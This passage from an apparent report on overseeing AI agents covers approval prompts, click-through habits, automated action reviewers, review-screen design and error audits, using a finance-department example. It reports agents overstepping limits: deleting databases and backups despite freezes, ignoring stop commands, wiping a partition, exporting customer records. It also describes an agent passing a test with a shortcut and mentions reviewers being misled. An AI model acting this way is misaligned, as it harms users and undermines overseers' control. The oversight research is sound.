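A department may also use a better agent to take on harder work. If it does so until the agent is again right only nine times in ten, the clerk will see errors as often as before. Any fall in the share of errors the clerk catches could then come from the harder work, but not from errors being rarer. Beck and colleagues' online workers caught most copying mistakes in the emissions tables, but fewer than a third of the errors about which emissions to count. An overseer who is as careful as before may catch far fewer errors when the kind of error changes.

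If reliability stays the same, any fall in detection raises the uncaught-error rate. In the table's illustrative case, detection falls from 80 to 40 per cent and the uncaught-error rate triples to 6 per cent. The department has more errors in its accounts even though its model has improved. If it had kept the agent on its old work, the clerk would have had fewer errors to find.

The evidence about skill matters more when an agent takes over planning as well as execution than when it only becomes more reliable. Such an agent has a higher degree of automation, so the lumberjack effect may apply. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too much on AI especially when the work is slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer has an agent write in an unfamiliar language. A capable agent encourages such projects because the programmer no longer has to learn the language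 first.

Most departments would delegate a mixture of old and new work. Suppose the agent now gets 99 per cent of the old tasks right, and the clerk catches 30 per cent of its errors on them. On the new tasks, the agent gets 90 per cent right and the clerk catches 40 per cent of its errors. The overall uncaught-error rate then exceeds the original 2 per cent once new tasks make up about a quarter of the work. A manager who looked only at the old tasks would miss this, because the rate on those tasks is now 0.7 per cent.

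Delegating the harder work may still be worthwhile. If people would get 8 per cent of the new tasks wrong by hand, an error rate of 6 per cent is an improvement. Users also don't always offset the whole gain in reliability by delegating harder tasks. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate rose even as its researchers gave them more complex tasks, so a department that keeps reliability fixed at 90 per cent is an extreme case.

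Better agents plausibly make people worse at catching the errors that remain, although the evidence for lasting skill loss is mixed. This doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. If the work stays the same, a large improvement in the agent reduces uncaught errors even if people become much less vigilant, while a modest improvement can increase them if oversight was good to begin with. The claim that better agents leave more errors uncaught is most convincing when people use them for work in which they are less able to recognise errors.

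## Choosing which actions a person must approve

The finance department can require its agent to get a person's approval before doing something irreversible, such as sending a payment. The department has to choose which actions are worth interrupting someone for, because people who must approve everything tend to stop reading the requests.

### How approval prompts work

An agent acts by calling tools, such as a command that deletes a file or a web request that submits a form. The software around the agent checks each call against a list of rules, then allows it, blocks it, or pauses and shows it to the user to approve or refuse. Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also approve the same type of action for the rest of a session.

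Whether a person must approve an action usually depends on what the action can affect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs on the user's computer in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current project and blocks network access by default. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user, for example before it acts outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions and each led to around ten actions, so approving every action would mean about 40 interruptions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. If they had to approve each command, they would therefore mostly be reviewing work they meant to leave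 to the agent.

### What people do with the prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex. The figure alone can't show this, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve those too. If a share p of requests is bad, and a user refuses a share d of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, then

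share approved = 1 − pd − (1 − p)f

Suppose one request in a hundred is bad. A user who refuses every bad request and 2 per cent of the good ones will approve 97 per cent of all requests, and so will a user who reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent at random.

Data from OpenAI give some idea of how many approval requests should be refused. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 720 went outside the sandbox and would have needed a person's approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead and refused seven, or about 1 per cent. Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent, so by this standard they are not especially lax, although the two products may require approval for different kinds of action.

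An experiment by Anthropic gives much better evidence that people approve actions carelessly. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

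Approval becoming a habit would explain that fall, but people who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, so habit may not explain all of it. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully than they did.

People also turn off prompts when they are frequent. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or set the product to stop prompting them about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. A department that requires approval for every action may therefore have less oversight than one that requires it for only a few.

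Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The share of turns (the stretches of work between instructions) that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

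This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. Users made about a third of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The data show that these users still pay some attention, but don't measure what share of errors they catch.

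### A rule for when to ask

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents lose much of their value if people must review every action. They also argue that prompts and pause buttons don't provide real oversight if people can't see enough to use them. They recommend interruptions at deliberately chosen points. One way to choose those points is to weigh the benefit of each prompt against the burden it places on the user.

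Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that a person who is asked will notice, H the harm avoided by stopping it, and k the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

p × d × H > k

The burden k includes the time spent reading the request, the disruption to other work, the agent's wait, and any good actions the person refuses by mistake. H is small when the action is easy to reverse.

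Suppose the finance department's agent edits a script in a folder that keeps earlier versions. One edit in a hundred is wrong, restoring the old version takes five minutes, and the clerk notices 60 per cent of bad edits. An approval prompt then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × 300 seconds, or 1.8 seconds. If reading the edit takes 20 seconds, the agent shouldn't ask for approval. Asking would save time only if more than one edit in nine were wrong.

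Suppose the agent is about to send £5,000 that the department can't recover if it goes to the wrong supplier. With the same error and detection rates, asking the clerk to approve the payment prevents an average loss of £30. If the clerk's time is worth £30 an hour and the check takes two minutes, asking costs £1, so it is worthwhile. The break-even payment is about £167. If the clerk catches only 13.6 per cent of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the break-even payment rises to about £735.

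A file edit is easy to reverse, but that helps only if someone finds the mistake before it causes harm. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, blocking authorized users and admitting unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Reverting the edit could not undo that exposure. In such cases, the best time to ask a person for approval is often just before publication or payment, when one approval can cover many earlier edits.

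Each prompt can also make people less attentive to later ones. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a week, including 16 payments, and gets 1 per cent of the payments and 1 per cent of the other actions wrong. A wrong payment loses £2,000, and any other mistake costs £2 to put right. A prompt costs £1 for a payment and 10p for anything else. The table uses the testers' detection rates of 5 per cent after many prompts and 17 per cent after few, and a rate of 60 per cent for a clerk who checks properly.

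| Policy | Detection rate | Weekly cost of prompts | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | none | £0 | £360 | £360 |
| Ask about everything | 5% | £214 | £342 | £556 |
| Ask about payments only | 17% | £16 | £305 | £321 |
| Ask about payments only | 60% | £16 | £168 | £184 |

On these figures, asking about everything is worse than never asking. Even if a clerk somehow kept catching 60 per cent of errors, the policy would barely break even, because the 1,984 prompts about minor actions cost about £198 and save only £24.

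### How often to check during a long task

This rule considers one action at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow, so a check also saves the time of redoing them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, models this trade-off.

They began by watching eight people use existing agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model finds the schedule of checks that minimises the total time this takes. With equal times for every step, the expected time from the last verified step i, if the next check comes after step j, is

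T(i, j) = c + P₀V(j) + Σ Pₘ[(m − i)g + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. P₀ is the chance that all of these steps are right, and Pₘ is the chance that step m is the first wrong one. A check takes time c, inspecting a step takes g, explaining the correction takes f, and redoing a step takes r. V(x) is the shortest expected time from a verified step x to the end. A computer works backwards from the final step, which always gets a check, to find the best earlier steps to check.

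In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. In the model, each step had an 87.5 to 93 per cent chance of being correct, at which rate an agent would finish about a third of the tasks without a mistake. Participants did each kind of task once with a single check at the end and once with checks on the model's schedule. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it.

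Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, where the schedule cut the time taken by about 29 per cent. It cut the time by about 2 per cent when the error came in the middle of a run and increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error, so the average saving would be smaller in ordinary use, where some runs have none.

The saving also shrinks as agents improve. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when reliability per step was 70 per cent or lower, but only a final check when it was 99 per cent.

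That schedule would be bad for an agent that makes a payment at step eight, because the model counts only time and leaves out any harm an error does before the check. The model also assumes that a check always reveals an error, but participants failed to identify an error in five of the 40 runs that Zhou and colleagues watched at the start of their study. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The finance department could use their model to decide when the clerk should look over a long job, and still require approval before any large payment.

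### Narrowing the agent's work

A product team can reduce the need for approval by offering only tasks well within the limit of the agent's reliability. On the earlier figures, the finance department already saves time by having the clerk do complex invoices by hand. Taking these invoices away from the agent would also cut its errors from 10.2 to 2.7 per hundred invoices received.

The same limit wastes time if the agent improves. With an agent that gets 60 per cent of complex invoices right, doing one by hand would take about 11 minutes longer than delegating it, after allowing for errors. A team therefore needs to test its limit again with each new model.

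Limits work best when the product can detect unsuitable work before it starts. It can easily reject invoices in a foreign currency, but not invoices that become confusing halfway through. A crude limit also blocks work the agent does well. Wang and colleagues report that Figma disabled its whole Make Design feature after the tool repeatedly reproduced Apple's weather app, so users also lost the designs that had nothing wrong with them.

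Restricting an agent's permissions can be less wasteful than restricting its tasks. An agent without access to the bank account can still match invoices and prepare payments for someone else to send. Written instructions are a weaker safeguard, since an agent may not follow them. Replit's agent deleted a founder's database even though the founder had told it to make no changes.

### Approving irreversible actions and undoing the rest

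Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for approval only for those would ask about once in every 125 actions. The share would probably be higher in a finance department, because nearly half of the actions in the study were in software engineering. The figure is also uncertain because Claude classified the actions with little information about the wider systems in which they took place.

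A product team can easily misjudge which actions are irreversible. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing the cache of a single project when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Data copied outside a company can't be recalled either, though copying may seem safe because the original stays in place. At one financial services firm, a request that looked like routine administration led an agent to export 45,000 customer records with no approval step.

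People lost control in several ways in the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. An incident can appear in more than one row, and the counts cover simple chatbots and voice assistants as well as agents that worked alone.

| What people lacked | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A view of what the agent was doing | 38 | Claude Cowork removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop |
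| Awareness of an error before it spread | 152 | Lovable's reversed access check |
| A way to pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | Replit's agent ignored an explicit freeze |
| Time to stop a visible failure | 60 | A Cursor agent deleted a company's production database and backups in about nine seconds |
| A stop or handover that worked | 42 | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after repeated commands to stop |
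| A way to repair the damage | 42 | Antigravity's deleted partition |

The agent was taking the lead in 54 of the 60 incidents where people had no time to stop a visible failure. A stop button would have been little use against a deletion that took nine seconds. Requiring a person's approval beforehand could have prevented it, as could backups that the agent had no permission to delete.

When an action can be undone, an error does less harm, so many approval prompts are unnecessary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can edit files inside a project without a further check because version control lets the user review the changes. The finance department could similarly hold payments for a day before releasing them. If its daily reconciliation caught 80 per cent of wrong payments in that time, the payment size above which approval is worthwhile would rise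 from £167 to about £833.

The hold would also delay payments to suppliers, and it would achieve nothing if nobody checked the payments during the day. Other forms of undo need storage and engineering work. Wang and colleagues point out that designers can't simply add undo afterwards, because it works only if the agent has left intact whatever the reversal requires. Sometimes the damage also falls on someone else. One agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and then couldn't restore the person's place.

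### Adding a second automated check

A second AI system can review risky actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing within the project go ahead without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

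Anthropic ran the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment, and the classifier blocked 937. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

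Anthropic could have caught more of the 52 bad actions by accepting more false alarms. The classifier begins with a fast filter that missed only 6.6 per cent of them but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second check reduces the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but lets more bad actions through.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of invented test cases in which an agent overreached, and it stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode. It reviews only actions that leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

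Evidence from ordinary use also favours the automated check, but less conclusively. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

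An automated check takes extra computing and sometimes blocks good work. In the earlier example of 2,000 actions a week, suppose the check catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of good actions, with each wrong block costing £1. The total cost is then about £80 a week, less than half that of the best policy in the table. If a clerk also approves every payment and catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors, the total falls to £57. If the clerk catches only 17 per cent, it rises to £85, because the approvals cost more than they save. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

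### Removing the person

If nobody else checks the agent, removing an approver who catches 13.6 per cent of its errors would increase uncaught errors by about 16 per cent, while removing one who catches 60 per cent would multiply them by two and a half. A department therefore loses little protection by removing a poor approver. Passi and Singh warn that such approvers can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

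Cars offer a comparison between supervised and unsupervised automation. With driver assistance, the car does much of the driving, but a person must watch the road. Wang and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the highway. The driver had used the system regularly for months. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

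Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, and the company's own analyses have found that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. That is strong evidence that a car can do without a driver on the roads where Waymo operates. But the analyses don't compare Waymo's cars with people supervising driver assistance, and a single Tesla crash is too little evidence to make that comparison.

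A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over in situations it handles badly. Waymo offers rides only within set areas, which limits the situations its cars have to handle, but passengers who want to go further need another way to travel.

An office agent rarely has a record like Waymo's. Injury crashes are hard to miss, but a wrong payment may go unnoticed for months, so a department can't infer from a lack of complaints that its agent is safe to run without approval. The department could start by letting the agent make small routine payments without approval, since a mistake there costs little, and still have the clerk approve the large ones.

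## Helping the overseer notice and check errors

Once the finance department has decided which actions need approval, it can help the clerk check them more effectively by changing what the screen shows and when, how the clerk trains, and how often the clerk does the matching by hand. Experiments, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, support some of these remedies, but others are only proposals.

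### Declining to answer

An agent that can't tell which purchase order an invoice belongs to can leave the match blank, which shows the clerk where to look. If it picks the most likely order instead, the guess looks the same as a well-supported match, so the clerk has to find it among all the others.

Suppose two agents each match 80 invoices in 100 correctly. The first guesses at the remaining 20 and gets them all wrong, while the second leaves 15 blank and guesses wrongly at five. A clerk who catches 60 per cent of errors will leave eight in the first agent's work and two in the second's, if the clerk fills in the blanks correctly. Errors are rarer among the second agent's matches, so the clerk may catch a smaller share of them, but even a clerk who caught none would leave only five. If each blank or caught error takes ten minutes to fix, the blanks take two and a half hours, compared with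 two hours for the 12 errors caught in the first agent's work.

Wickens and colleagues found that a wrong diagnosis did more harm than a missing one, which supports this reasoning. But their aid failed only once, so the result can't show how people treat an aid that often gives no diagnosis.

Leading models still guess a great deal. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its net score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In a 2026 ranking by the firm, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 per cent, and a net score of 43. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9 per cent, so it guessed on nearly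 three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

If a model answers a share k of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest, then

share of its answers that are wrong = (1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g)

For Fable 5.1 this is about 26 per cent. If it guessed on only one in ten of the questions it couldn't answer, the figure would be about 5 per cent, with no gain in knowledge. These figures don't measure error rates in office work, where an agent can look things up. A low guess rate doesn't prove that a model is good. The lowest in the ranking, 1 per cent, belonged to the little-known MiniCPM5-1B. A model that refused every question would have a guess rate of zero, so a buyer needs to see accuracy and guess rate together.

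An agent can also state how sure it is of each answer. This helps if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that matches it calls 70 per cent likely are right 70 per cent of the time. The clerk can then check the most doubtful matches first. Laboratory studies suggest that alarms that signal how likely a fault is, rather than only whether there is one, can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. But Agarwal and colleagues found that people put less effort into cases where an AI was confident, and an agent that misfiles a credit note may be entirely confident about it. Displaying uncertainty therefore helps people catch errors the agent is unsure about, but could make its confident errors harder to catch.

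### Explanations that shorten the check

An explanation can save the clerk work or merely reassure them. If the agent points to the line in the purchase order that lists forty chairs, the clerk can compare it with the invoice in seconds. If the agent writes that it matched the documents "on supplier, amount and delivery date", the clerk still has to find the line, and the assurance gives them a reason to skip the check.

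The evidence fits this distinction but doesn't quite prove it. Written explanations didn't help the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study overall, and citations seem to have made wrong answers more persuasive to the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study. But neither experiment varied how much an explanation shortened the check. Mitchell and colleagues add that users rarely examine explanations in detail and explanations can be wrong.

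A complete record of an agent's work can take too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read them, and might well find the answer faster with a list of birthplaces and a map. An agent's summary of its own reasoning is no substitute, because it can be incomplete or false. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. That would shorten the search for the relevant steps, but they haven't tested it.

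### What a passed test establishes

Passi and Singh base their recommendations on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

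Suppose the light changed five flies' speeds by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 units, an average of 5. An agent that uses only the fly with the most data gets the right answer if that happens to be the third fly. On the next video, it might be the fly that changed by 8, and the answer would be 60 per cent too high. Passing the test shows only that one answer was close on one set of data. A better test would alter the data for one of the other flies and run the program again, which would expose the error because the answer would stay the same when it should change.

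A review screen could replace "all checks passed" with a list of what the checks covered and what they left out. A general warning seems too weak, since the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues had one and still left most silent defects in the code. An entry such as "Refunds: not tested" would have pointed to the right test. The experiment included no such list, so the list's benefit is a guess. Someone also has to write down the requirements, and a reviewer may assume that anything missing from the list is safe.

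### Watching for a few telling signs, and giving better instructions

The lead researcher at the same laboratory could monitor an agent with very little reading. The agent had to label whether a leg was on the ground or swinging at each moment of a fly's walk. The researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Passi and Singh argue that products should show overseers a few signs of this kind instead of a scrolling log.

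The researcher also described an error that such a plot can hide. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between the two can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the plot still shows the legs alternating. A quick visual check is good at catching gross errors, but the overseer also needs a more exact check to catch small ones like this.

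Overseers can also prevent some errors by steering, which means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. One small trial compared a sparse prompt, which gave the goal and the data, with a full one that added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The agent did a little worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run because the agent had to process more text. Writing the full prompt also takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

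Steering works only against errors the user can foresee. A clerk who would think to write "subtract credit notes" would probably think to check for them too. The instruction still has a big advantage, because the clerk writes it only once but would have to remember the check every day.

The fieldwork shows how particular checks missed errors, but it can't show how often this happens. Examining agents was also the researchers' job, and they had more time and reason to look closely than most overseers do.

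### Judging before seeing the advice

People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the person has committed to their own. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before relying on an AI, in an experiment with 199 people. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a problem for companies that have to sell them.

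Later evidence suggests that judging first is only a partial defence. Some doctors in the 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones even though they had answered first. Every doctor in the study answered first, so it can't show whether they would have done worse otherwise. Judging first may also lead to disuse if people who have formed their own impression give a good aid too little weight, as those Bartlett and McCarley tested perhaps did.

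The main objection to judging first with agents is the time it takes. A routine invoice takes the clerk ten minutes to match by hand and two to check. Judging first on all forty would add more than five hours to the day and leave the agent with nothing useful to do, while judging first on two would add 16 minutes. In a lighter version, the clerk could commit to a test instead of an answer before opening the batch, for instance by noting which suppliers should have sent credit notes. This seems worth trying because most of the programmers who missed silent defects had failed to think of the right test.

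### Training people on failures

Telling people that a system can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students on the simulated space capsule that Manzey and colleagues later used. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. The experimenters had these students record every fault they saw and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so that they would notice the misses.

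In the test that followed, the aid caught nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent also missed that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. Both percentages are rough because there were only 23 students, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, at 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. The training was valuable because it taught the lesson when a missed fault did no harm, which could matter a lot for people overseeing an agent that gets payments wrong. However, the test lasted only 100 minutes, so it doesn't show how long the lesson lasts.

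The training also didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them look harder when the aid was silent. A clerk who has practised on wrong matches may therefore still trust the agent's list of duplicate invoices. The department should train staff on every kind of failure it knows about, although that training can't cover kinds it has never seen.

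### Handing the task back for a while

A department can also interrupt the automation and have the overseer do the task by hand for a short time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulator for three half-hour sessions while software monitored the engine display. Everyone was poor at noticing the software's failures for the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the display themselves for ten minutes before the software took over again. After that, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants whose software had run throughout.

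In one group, only the participants who had been monitoring badly had to take over manually, and detection improved in that group too. An employer could assign manual work only to the people who need it, if it can measure how well they monitor.

On the earlier figures, a routine invoice takes about seven minutes longer by hand than with the agent, after allowing for errors. Having the clerk do four a day by hand would add about 29 minutes. Each extra error the clerk catches saves about 50 minutes, because repairing it takes ten minutes and sorting it out later takes an hour. With about four errors a day, the manual work saves as much time as it takes if it raises the clerk's detection rate from 60 to about 75 per cent. It is unknown whether ten minutes of invoice matching would do that. The cockpit task was the same every time, while a clerk's invoices vary.

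Manual practice should be planned in advance. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* points out that people who have to take over when automation fails can be slower or less accurate than people who never had it. For someone who processes invoices, a fresh set on a quiet morning is better practice than taking over a botched batch partway through. Regular manual work may also preserve skill. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells pilots to keep up their manual flying for this reason, although the guidance does not show how much practice is enough.

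### Getting the benefit of variable reliability

People in the cockpit experiments caught far more of the software's failures when its reliability alternated than when it stayed constant. Making a good product less reliable at intervals, to keep its users alert, could therefore leave fewer faults unfixed. Software that always catches 14 of 16 faults, watched by people who catch a third of the rest, leaves 8.4 per cent of all faults unfixed. If the software instead alternates between catching 14 and catching nine, and people catch 82 per cent of the rest, 5.1 per cent remain unfixed. But the people would have to fix more than five times as many faults themselves.

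On these detection rates, varying reliability reduces uncaught errors only if the average number of errors rises by a factor of less than about 3.7. Suppose a vendor lets a 99 per cent reliable agent drop to 90 per cent half the time. Uncaught errors rise from about 0.7 to 1.0 per cent even if users become as watchful as the people in the cockpit, which the vendor can't be sure of.

An agent's reliability already differs from one kind of task to another, so designers can vary what its overseer experiences without degrading the agent. A mixed batch of tasks hides these differences. If the screen separates simple invoices from those with part deliveries or credit notes, and shows the past error rate for each group, a clerk checking invoices has a reason to change pace between groups. Bowden and colleagues found that people are better at catching a failure when they expect lower reliability,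 which supports this idea. The error rates have to be accurate, because a clerk who reads that a group is safe will check it less carefully. Short spells of manual work also break the monotony, and they don't make the agent less reliable.

### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues call many of these measures "cognitive scaffolding", meaning support for the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. They divide them into six kinds: friction at important moments, careful choice of what needs a decision, monitoring of the overseer, training, scheduling, and job design. They did not test any of the measures. Two of the proposals are new. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other would track whether an agent's writing becomes smoother or more confident as its reviewer tires.

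| Remedy | Closest evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training on failures | Bahner and colleagues: far fewer people overlooked the first missed fault | Simulated space capsule |
| Short spells of manual work | Parasuraman and colleagues: people caught more failures afterwards | Simulated cockpit |
| Judging first | Buçinca and colleagues: less reliance on wrong advice | Single AI answers |
| Declining to answer | Wickens and colleagues: no diagnosis did less harm than a wrong one | Simulated control process |
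| Written explanations | Kaufman and Murali: no overall gain in accuracy | Single lines of AI-written code |
| Clickable history of each output | Passi and Singh: recommendation, no test | Laboratory fieldwork |
| Questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | Mitchell and colleagues: proposal, no test of their own | AI agents in general |
| Breaks, rotation and rewards for careful review | Mitchell and colleagues: proposal, no test of their own | AI agents in general |

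The remedies with the clearest results come from the settings least like an agent's work. Some of the untested ones could also interfere with each other. A question that makes a clerk think the first time may be clicked through without thought by the fiftieth, so a department that adds such questions everywhere would recreate the problem with approval prompts. Job design avoids that difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using reviewers who don't benefit when the work passes and dropping output targets that discourage careful checking. A clerk with a quota of forty invoices a day has a reason to approve the fortieth however the screen is designed.

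### A redesigned review screen

Suppose the department's current screen lists the day's forty invoices, each with a green tick and a sentence from the agent explaining why the match is right. A button at the bottom approves them all. The department could make six changes.

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves doubtful matches blank, and they appear at the top | Guesses that look like sound matches |
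| Invoices appear in groups by type, each with its past error rate | A mistaken belief about how often the agent fails |
| The goods listed on the invoice and the order appear side by side | Opening both documents without taking in that one says chairs and the other desks |
| A list of what the software did and didn't check replaces the tick | Taking a passed check as proof that everything is right |
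| Each supplier's balance appears beside the one on the supplier's own statement | Errors that the clerk wouldn't think to look for |
| For two invoices a day, the match stays hidden until the clerk has chosen an order | Approving without forming a judgement, and losing practice |

Ordinary software should copy the descriptions of the goods straight from the documents, because the agent may repeat its own misreading in both columns if it writes them. The interface can show the agent's one-sentence explanation only after a click, so that a clerk who has already found something odd can still read it.

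The supplier's balance helps the clerk notice an error, as the alternating legs did for the biologists. Suppose the department owed a supplier £1,000 at the start of the month, received invoices for £3,000, paid £2,000, and was due a £400 credit for damaged chairs. It now owes £1,600, which is the balance the supplier shows. If the agent has filed the credit note as a cancelled invoice, the agent's balance is £2,000. Every invoice still matches its order, but the two balances differ by £400, so the clerk can notice the discrepancy without remembering the chairs.

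The two hidden matches take about 16 extra minutes a day. If the side-by-side view cuts each of the other 38 checks from two minutes to a minute and a half, it saves 19 minutes, so the new screen needn't slow the clerk down. The balance check works only for suppliers who send accurate statements. For the rest, the clerk still has to look for credit notes.

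## Measuring whether oversight works

A department that installs the new screen still won't know what share of the agent's errors its clerk catches. Its records will show that somebody reviewed every invoice, but a person can review an invoice without noticing its errors. The records will also show how many invoices the clerk approved. As with permission prompts, though, a careful clerk and one who rejects invoices at random can have the same approval rate. The department can ask how confident the clerk felt, but the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied were nearly as sure of their work when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed it.

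Counting the errors the clerk finds is more useful, but 60 in a month could be 60 out of 65 or 60 out of 600. To calculate a detection rate, the department has to know how many errors there were. It can have an expert recheck the clerk's work, or it can plant errors and count how many the clerk notices. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that employers respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining.

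### Building a seeded-error audit

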